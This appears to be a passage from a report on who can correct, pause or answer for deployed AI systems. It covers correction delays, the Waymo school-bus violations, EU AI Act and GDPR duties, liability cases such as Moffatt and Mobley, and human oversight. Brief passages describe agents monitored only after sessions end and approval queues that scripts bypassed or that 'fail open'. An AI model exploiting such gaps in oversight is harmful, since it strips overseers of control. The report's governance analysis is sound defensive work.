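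They found no named holder for the power to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops, and no feedback channel to tell that person when to use it. The published documents do name an executive who can allow staff to use a new model before its audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, with authority to expand a deployment but none to shrink it. Their own table makes the gap look a little narrower, because it also gives the executive a general power to restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The clearer gap is that nobody is named to halt a model already in use. (The companies may well have such a person and not say so in public, as the paper acknowledges.)

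The power to correct an agent might not be enough if the company uses it too late. One of the unsafe actions in the paper is ordering a shutdown after the agent has done the damage. In the arrangement the paper reconstructs, automated monitors review an agent's work after a session ends, and a person looks at a flagged case about half an hour later. Some agents work for hours or a whole day, so a colleague may already have accepted the agent's code by the time the alert arrives. The order could be late because the alert sat in a queue or because the company's procedure for approving a shutdown was slow.

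### The arithmetic of delay

A simple sum shows how much a delay costs:

Faults before correction = faults per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to change)

As an illustration, suppose an assistant gives 2,000 answers a day and 1% of them, or 20 a day, are faulty. The firm takes two days to notice and decides at once what to do. If it can install a working filter in four hours, the assistant gives about 43 faulty answers before the correction. If the firm has to wait 21 days for a retrained model, the assistant gives 460.

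| Response | Faults before full correction |
|---|---|
| Detect in two days, filter in four hours | 43 |
| Detect in half a day, filter in four hours | 13 |
| Detect in two days, retrain in 21 days | 460 |
| Detect in two days, filter out 80% of faults in four hours, retrain in 21 days | 127 |

Of the 43 faults in the top row, 40 happen before anyone notices the problem. A firm with a quick fix available should therefore spend its effort on detection, because even an instant filter would prevent only three more faults. A firm that depends on retraining would gain little from faster detection but a great deal from a temporary filter, even one that misses some faults. The time to decide is easy to overlook because it involves no technical work, but a week's wait for a committee would add 140 faults to the 43 in the top row.

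The sum assumes a steady rate of faults and a change that takes effect everywhere at once. If a firm updates its machines gradually over ten days, the rollout adds about as many faults as a five-day delay would. The sum also counts every fault equally, which is reasonable for misquoted opening hours but not for advice that could kill someone. Where even one fault is too many, correcting it afterwards is too late, and the system needs a control that acts before the output or action takes effect.

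### Trying the power in a drill

The times in the sum should come from a drill, because people tend to estimate them from how the process works when everything goes well. A job description or contract is weak evidence that someone can stop a system. Jarmak recommends testing each power with the identity that the responsible person uses at work, rather than accepting an administrator's demonstration. An administrator's account usually has every permission, so the demonstration shows that the off switch works but not that the duty manager has access to it.

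For the drain assistant, the software firm could set up a copy of the product to recommend mixing two made-up cleaning products. Without warning the staff, an organiser would send a complaint about it to the ordinary customer-service address on a Saturday evening. The retailer's duty manager would have to deal with it using only their own login and whatever telephone numbers they have. The organiser would record when the complaint was sent, when the manager learned of the fault, when somebody decided to act and when the assistant's answers changed, to get the three delays in the sum. The organiser would then ask the question again in different words, and in a conversation that was already open, to check whether the change had held.

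Testers should also break something on purpose. Jarmak describes her own approval queue, which was meant to hold certain commands until a person agreed to them. Scripts could bypass it when some components were missing. Another of her systems was supposed to block code changes until somebody had reproduced the failure, but it stopped blocking them when one program was absent from the machine. Engineers say that a control like this "fails open". Her examples don't show how common the problem is, but a drill in which everything works as planned would have missed both. A drill should also include the absence of the named person, since faults can occur while that person is on leave.

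Testers should run these drills on a contained copy of the system, because disabling part of an approval step on the live system could let through the action that the step exists to prevent.

### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly failed to do so in Austin during the 2025–26 school year. Waymo developed the driving software, runs the taxi service and owns every car affected, so it didn't face the divided control that makes the drain case hard. Even so, the violations continued after its first fix.

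The problem became public in September 2025, when a television station in another city, Atlanta, aired video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October because of that report. NHTSA said the car first stopped, then steered round the front of the bus close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time.

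Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer notifies the agency of a recall. Its cars already had a feature to stop them obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. In Leveson's terms, the car had a bad model, because its prediction was wrong, and a badly ranked goal, because the software gave more weight to clearing the road than to staying put.

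The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault occurred on 22 September, and its own monitoring picked it up. During October, its engineers noticed these events becoming more frequent and found the cause. A company committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The update reached the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, and the rollout ended 56 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every four days. At that rate, up to four of them would have come in the 18 days between the decision and the end of the rollout.

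The Austin school district counted incidents using video from cameras on its buses, and its November letter to Waymo listed 19. At least five happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to a news report reposted by techyes as *Waymo school buses probe*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but a delayed update cannot explain an incident the district reported on 1 December, or those of 12 and 14 January. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported a district total of 20 in early January, and Education Week (2026) reported 23 later that month. On these figures, about 14 incidents came before the update and nine after it.

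Waymo decided on 2 December to hold a recall and filed the report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the update. The recall made no further changes to the cars, but it put Waymo's explanation and remedy on the public record, where the regulator could later check them against events.

Six public and private bodies had some part in the matter, and only Waymo could change how the cars behaved at a bus stop.

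| Party | What it could see | What it could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Video of each violation from its buses | Report to the police; ask Waymo to change the software or pause | No means of acting on the cars |
| Waymo | Its cars' records, its software and the outside complaints | Change the software, its remote staff's work, or where and when the cars drive | Violations continued after the cause it had identified was fixed |
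| City of Austin | Violations that the district or police reported | Issue tickets | Penalties after the event; no access to the software |
| State of Texas | Reports from cities, schools and the press | Set traffic law and the terms on which driverless cars use its roads | Broad powers, poorly suited to one manoeuvre |
| NHTSA | Public reports and whatever it required Waymo to hand over | Investigate, press for a recall, examine the remedy | Relied on Waymo to write and install any fix |
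| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Evidence from Waymo, the district and its own inquiry | Determine the probable cause and recommend changes | Cannot order a change |

Tickets were a signal to Waymo as well as a cost, but the signal may be weak. The headline figures in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) suggest that a company can collect many tickets for the same behaviour before the behaviour stops.

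The district's best idea, which required no knowledge of software, was to ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Atlanta's schools, which had recorded six violations, made a similar request. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Nine days later, the agency formally demanded evidence in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025). The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused to pause, and repeated its request in January.

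Waymo temporarily suspended its taxis in San Antonio after one of its empty cars drove into floodwater there on 20 April 2026, and it restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, Transport Topics reported. So it had the means and the authority to pause service in Austin, but it judged that the risk did not justify doing so. In support of that judgement, Waymo points to its low rate of injury crashes. No collisions had resulted from this fault, and passengers without a robotaxi might travel with a human driver who also passes school buses. But the district was asking for a pause of only a few hours on school days, which would have protected children whether or not the engineers had found every cause.

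A car that stops correctly for a school bus can still pass it after a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a question to a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

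The November update set the cars to give priority to staying still for a bus with active signals, but that did not help when a remote assistant had just told the car that the signals were off. An STPA analyst would have listed the assistant's answer as a separate control action and asked how it could be wrong, what the assistant could see on the screen and how long they had to decide. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the mistake. If bad video caused it, Waymo would have to improve the video. If the assistant misunderstood the question, training or a clearer prompt might be enough. A safer design might keep the car still until its own sensors confirmed that the arms had folded, whatever the assistant answered, although the car would then sometimes block a road unnecessarily.

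On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was good enough, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry will also look for the causes of those later incidents. It has not reached a finding, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

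The word "most" shows that the update did not end the problem, but not that it failed to reduce it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when the rollout finished, and much more time has passed since. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure of violations, and the first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to one. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove past, before and after each change. Waymo's records should show how often its cars met a stopped bus, and the cameras on the buses can show when a car failed to wait.

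## Who the law holds responsible

A court or regulator usually begins by asking what role a firm played in relation to an AI system, rather than who can correct it. The firm's duties follow from that role, and what the firm calls itself matters little. A company that calls itself a "platform" may legally be a manufacturer, and a shop that considers itself only a customer may be a data controller. A firm can also take on a new role by putting its logo on somebody else's product.

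Several laws usually apply together. In Europe, duties under the AI Act depend on what a firm did with a system and what the system is for. Data protection law applies if the system handles information about identifiable people. Civil liability depends on who was harmed, what kind of harm they suffered and where it happened. The retailer in the drain case could have almost no obligations under one of these laws and extensive obligations under another.

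### Roles under the AI Act

The Act's definitions are in Article 3, which the European Commission publishes online. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than personal purposes. (The Act also has the word "operator", which covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors alike, so a contract that gives duties to "the operator" needs careful reading.)

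In the drain case, the AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. The software firm is the provider of an AI system. The retailer appears to be a deployer, but if it commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own name, it may also be a provider, even without having written any of the code.

Under Article 53, the AI company must document its model and show the documents to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They are mostly duties to inform, and none obliges the company to change a model that gives dangerous advice about drains. The Act requires more of developers whose models pose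 "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Reed and colleagues list duties to evaluate the model, guard against misuse and report incidents.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its weights and architecture public is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that builds on such a model may therefore have the most freedom to change it but the weakest claim to information about its faults.

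Firms that train somebody else's model further can become model providers themselves, but according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the working threshold, a third of the computing power used to train the original. A software firm that tunes a leading model to talk about household goods will use far less than that.

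The Act's main duties to correct a system apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for decisions about employment, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. A shop's chat assistant is not among them. The software firm must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but the Act has little bearing on what the machine recommends for a drain.

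Suppose the retailer also buys a program that ranks job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the supplier, among other things, to build the program to the Act's technical requirements (including the design for human oversight in Article 14), put it through a formal assessment before sale, register it and keep any logs the supplier controls.

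Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and tell its deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. A provider can easily disable a system that runs on its own servers, but it may be unable to make the system comply if the fault is in a language model that it rents from a developer.

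Article 26 sets out the retailer's own duties. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the program and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the program may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Reed and colleagues note that most of a deployer's duties require it to take care, while the duty to suspend is absolute.

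The drafters took some account of what the retailer can control. It answers for the quality of the input data, and for keeping the logs, only so far as it controls them. It is also able to suspend use, since a shop can stop using a program it doesn't understand. Noticing a reason to suspend is harder. If a program ranks women slightly below equally good men, no single result looks wrong, and a shop that hires ten people a year will not see a pattern. Reed and colleagues add that firms have an incentive to monitor less, because careful monitoring produces the evidence that obliges a firm to act, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

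None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment program, from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the dates were moved mainly because the technical standards that firms need to show compliance were late.

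According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without the new obligations, as long as its design stays materially the same. If the design changes significantly, all the obligations apply. This concession spares firms from rebuilding products that work, but it also gives the provider of a faulty old system a reason to prefer a small patch to a thorough repair.

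A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 ties a firm's duty more closely to what it controls, which is the design for a provider and the use for a deployer. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to generate such material.

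### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Article 25 gives three ways in which this happens:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though the two firms may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which means a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose.
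- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Instead of buying the recruitment program, the retailer could have its chat assistant rank job applicants. This would take an afternoon and require only new instructions and a folder of CVs. The retailer would then be the provider of a high-risk system and, once the rules apply, would have to assess the conformity of a product built on a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The software firm would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

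The Omnibus spelled out what a first provider must do for a firm that takes over its role. The provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale may well be enough, and any careful supplier will include it. This is fair to the software firm, which never agreed to supply a recruitment tool. But a retailer that turns the system into one, perhaps because nobody read the terms, has all the duties of a provider without any right to the help it needs to carry them out.

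A firm that sets out to build a high-risk system is better placed, because it and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance it will need. This duty also covers suppliers of general-purpose models, even open-source ones, although it is hard to see how a written agreement would work when a developer publishes its weights and has no contact with the firms that download them.

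### The data controller and the Dutch tax authority

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for being able to prove it. Cobbe and colleagues noted that the customer of an AI service will probably be the controller.

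A data controller cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its AI system. Reed and colleagues explain that if an organisation lets an AI system decide how to process people's data, the choice to use that system is itself a decision about the purposes and means of processing. The organisation made that decision, so it answers for what the system then does.

Reed and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their example. The tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and its efforts to recover money from them did serious and lasting damage. Reed and colleagues report that the tax authority argued it had not broken the rule against discriminatory profiling, because no human had personally decided to discriminate and the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection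 authority rejected this argument. An organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

That account of the defence needs some caution, because the government's public position was different. In a 2021 letter to the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, the State Secretary for Finance recalled sending members the regulator's report and endorsing its conclusions. Officials may have made the argument during the investigation, but the ministry was not defending it in parliament.

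The argument is weak in any case, because people made the decisions that mattered. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the regulator found that the authority had processed applicants' dual nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way and should have deleted the information, which somebody chose to keep. In April 2022 the regulator fined the authority again, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) names the Minister of Finance as the controller. A minister doesn't operate the software but can order officials to stop using it.

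Neither fine settled whether the authority's other tools were sound. In December 2025, four years after the State Secretary's letter, the authority sent the regulator a plan for testing the tools it uses to select cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026).

On paper, the GDPR requires a result, whatever the reason for a failure. Reed and colleagues think it is softer in practice, because regulators tend to be more lenient with organisations that followed their guidance, and no system of governance can eliminate risk. They think the real standard is something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. A small controller may still struggle to meet that standard if its supplier doesn't share the information that due diligence requires.

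### Product liability

A fine does not compensate the flatmate in hospital, who needs a civil claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

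The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes on a disk, inside a device or over the internet. An AI developer can therefore be a manufacturer, and so can a firm that sells the product under its own name. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

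Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could generally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. That made sense for products such as kettles, which manufacturers don't change after sale. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through somebody else, but it is not liable merely because an owner failed to install an update it had supplied. The developer of a hosted model therefore remains exposed to liability throughout the model's life, while the developer of a downloaded model has a better defence once it has published a safe version.

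Of the rules here, this one most closely matches liability to the power to correct. It still might not help the flatmate, because it is uncertain whether bad advice is a defect. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new directive likewise excludes information as such. The software firm could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The flatmate would reply that the product is the software, and that software which recommends a poisonous mixture to anyone with a blocked drain lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The flatmate has the stronger argument, because the program was sold to generate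 answers, whereas a newspaper only carries what somebody wrote. But the directive does not apply until 9 December, so no court has yet ruled on this question under it.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own.

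The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with some of those other claims. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. A person unfairly refused a job or a loan by an AI system must rely on national law and whatever evidence they can obtain.

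### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. In a Californian version of the drain case, the retailer could not argue in its defence that the assistant acted alone, but it could blame the software firm for a bad instruction. It could also dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, the issue on which Reed and colleagues expect autonomous systems to cause the most difficulty. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability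 of model developers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that it did not give bereavement fares after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund, but the airline refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to report the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

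Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission".

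Rivers decided the case in February 2024 on the basis of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care. The chatbot's statement was wrong, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The correct rule elsewhere on the website did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

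Air Canada said it would comply. The tribunal did not order any change to the chatbot. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning is ordinary consumer law, but it has become the standard example of an operator being held responsible for its chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The tribunal didn't need any, because the airline's duty came from its relationship with its customer. A retailer in Air Canada's position would be just as liable for an error from a model it could not alter, if reasonable care would have caught the error or kept the chatbot off the site.

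### Mobley v. Workday

In the Workday case, the claimants sued the supplier rather than the operators. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed the suit in 2023. He alleged that companies using Workday's recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his application (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

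US discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was covered either as an employment agency or as an agent of the employers, since federal law also extends to employers' agents. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, did not accept the first argument, because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates. On the second, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

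Lin made that ruling in July 2024. In *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Karasik, Maatman and Schaller read it as a warning to every vendor of AI screening tools. Lin distinguished a tool that only applies an employer's criteria from one that takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. She also saw no reason to treat software that makes such decisions differently from a human. One of Mobley's rejections came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had looked at the application. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

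Court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software during the relevant period at about 1.1 billion, according to Sellers. Many of those rejections were of the same people, and the count is not evidence of bias. On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's own discrimination law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, attribute this to the allegation that Workday designs and operates the tools from California. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it controlled them from there. Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software had screened her out based on signs of medical leave and treatment, but dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim about Asian American applicants.

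On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has found that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says its technology considers only qualifications and the company tests its products rigorously.

The plaintiffs will not see the results of those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that legal privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A company has good reason to want candid legal advice about its product, but the ruling lets the firm best able to measure the problem keep its measurements from the people it may have harmed.

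If the agent theory survives, the firm that can change the tool can be held liable, but employers will not be released from liability. Sellers quotes a lawyer's view that the federal equal opportunities agency holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. An employer can stop using the software or have staff read every application, but it can't retrain the software. It also sees only its own applicants, while Workday can compare results across thousands of employers.

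### What supplier contracts change

Once the law determines who must pay the injured person, three kinds of contract clause set who ultimately bears the cost. A warranty is a promise about the product, and a supplier that sells its service "as is" makes as few promises as it can. A cap limits what the supplier will pay if something goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a particular kind of claim.

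Suppose the flatmate wins €40,000 from the retailer. The retailer pays €300 a month for the assistant, under a contract that caps the software firm's liability at a year's fees. The retailer can recover at most €3,600 from the firm and bears the other €36,400, even if the fault lay entirely in an instruction the firm wrote.

Such terms are common. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues mapped the terms of a sample of generative AI companies in early 2023 for *Private Ordering and Generative AI*. They found that the companies presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a search engine or social network, although their models generate the content. Users typically got the rights to the output but also bore the risk that it infringed copyright. In 2025, Olga Mack published through Stanford Law School figures on business contracts from the contract-rating company TermScout. Of the AI suppliers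 in the data, 88% capped their own liability but only 38% capped the customer's, and 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but a household-goods shop generally can't.

Under its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and capped its liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. It agreed to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property. In return, customers agreed to cover OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built. Under a clause like that, even if the flatmate sues the AI company and wins, the company can recover the cost from the software firm.

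A contract between firms can't take away an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive, so the flatmate can still sue the software firm whatever it agreed with the retailer. A cap on the supplier's liability also gives the customer no additional power over the product. It reduces the supplier's financial incentive to repair the product and leaves the loss with the customer, which can't repair it.

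### Each duty and the control it needs

The table covers the usual case, in which different firms develop the model, build the product and use it. It lists the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as they will stand once they apply.

| Duty | Who holds it | Control needed to meet it | Does the duty-holder have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell integrators what a model can and can't do (AI Act, Article 53) | Model provider | Knowledge of its own model | Yes for general limits; **lacks** knowledge of each use |
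| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system (Article 20) | System provider | Power over the product and the model inside it | Can withdraw or disable a hosted product; **lacks** power to retrain a rented model |
| Meet all of a provider's duties after giving a system a high-risk purpose (Article 25) | Former deployer | Documentation, test access and influence over the design | **Lacks** all three if the supplier ruled out high-risk uses |
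| Monitor a high-risk system and report risks (Article 26) | Deployer | Logs, and enough cases to reveal a pattern | Partly; a small deployer **lacks** enough cases |
| Suspend use of a risky system (Article 26) | Deployer | An off switch and a reason to use it | Yes, once it knows of the risk |
| Process personal data lawfully and prove it (GDPR) | Data controller | Understanding of how the system uses the data | Can stop the processing; often **lacks** insight into a supplier's model |
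| Compensate people injured by a defective product (Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturer | Power to update the product | Yes for a hosted product; **lacks** power over copies whose owners don't update |
| Take reasonable care that a chatbot's answers are accurate (*Moffatt*) | Operator | Ability to test, correct or remove the chatbot | Can test and remove it; **lacks** power to correct a fault in a supplier's model |
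| Avoid discrimination in hiring | Employer | Ability to test the screening tool and change it | Can stop using it; **lacks** the vendor's data and access to the model |
| The same duty, if the agent theory in *Mobley* succeeds | Vendor | The same | Yes, unless the bias comes from the employer's own criteria |
| Bear losses above the supplier's cap (contract) | Customer | Power to prevent the loss | **Lacks** it whenever the fault is in the supplier's part |

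## When a human reviewer can change the outcome

The AI Act requires the retailer to assign a competent person to oversee its recruitment program. What that person can change depends partly on when they see the program's output.

Some organisations require a person to approve each action before the AI system takes it. A recruiter who must approve every rejection can stop a bad one before the applicant hears of it. But the process then moves only as fast as the recruiter, and a reviewer with hundreds of approval requests has only seconds for each.

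Other organisations let the system act while a person supervises it and can interrupt, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. Supervision takes little work while things go well, but the system carries on unless somebody objects, so a supervisor who isn't paying attention in effect approves everything it does.

Review after the fact, such as an appeal or a monthly check of a sample, gives the reviewer more time and often more information. It suits reversible decisions. In the drain case it would have come too late for the flatmate, although a staff member reading the chat logs might have protected the next customer.

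As with complaints in the Dutch welfare office, a reviewer usually deals with one case at a time, and the program stays the same unless someone collects the overrides and sends them to the supplier.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system must make possible. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, use it as their main example of a rule that ordinary product testing can't easily check. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

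- understand what it can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias";
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

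The words "safe state" matter because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. For example, a car that stops in the fast lane is more dangerous than one that pulls over first.

All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

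The list thoroughly covers understanding and the means of acting, but it omits time, which is also a condition for control. The retailer's recruiter could have all five abilities and still lack the time to review each application properly, with 400 to check in one morning.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system, even though the bias arises at the deployer, where the reviewers work. A warning in the provider's interface doesn't change the deployer's staffing. The Act also calls only for reviewers to be aware of the bias. A regulator would struggle to prove that the bias had affected a decision, because many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with.

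### Over-reliance, fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias was familiar in aviation long before modern AI. Research summarised in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that people given an answer by a computer tend not to look for evidence against it, especially when short of time. Reviewers who feel less expert than the system are also reluctant to challenge it. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.)

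Fatigue is a separate problem from too much trust in the system. Even a reviewer who doesn't trust the system at all may stop reading by the hundredth similar request.

Automation can also erode the skill that a reviewer needs, because someone who takes over only in an emergency gets little practice at the ordinary work. In the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a job because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. Designers also leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest.

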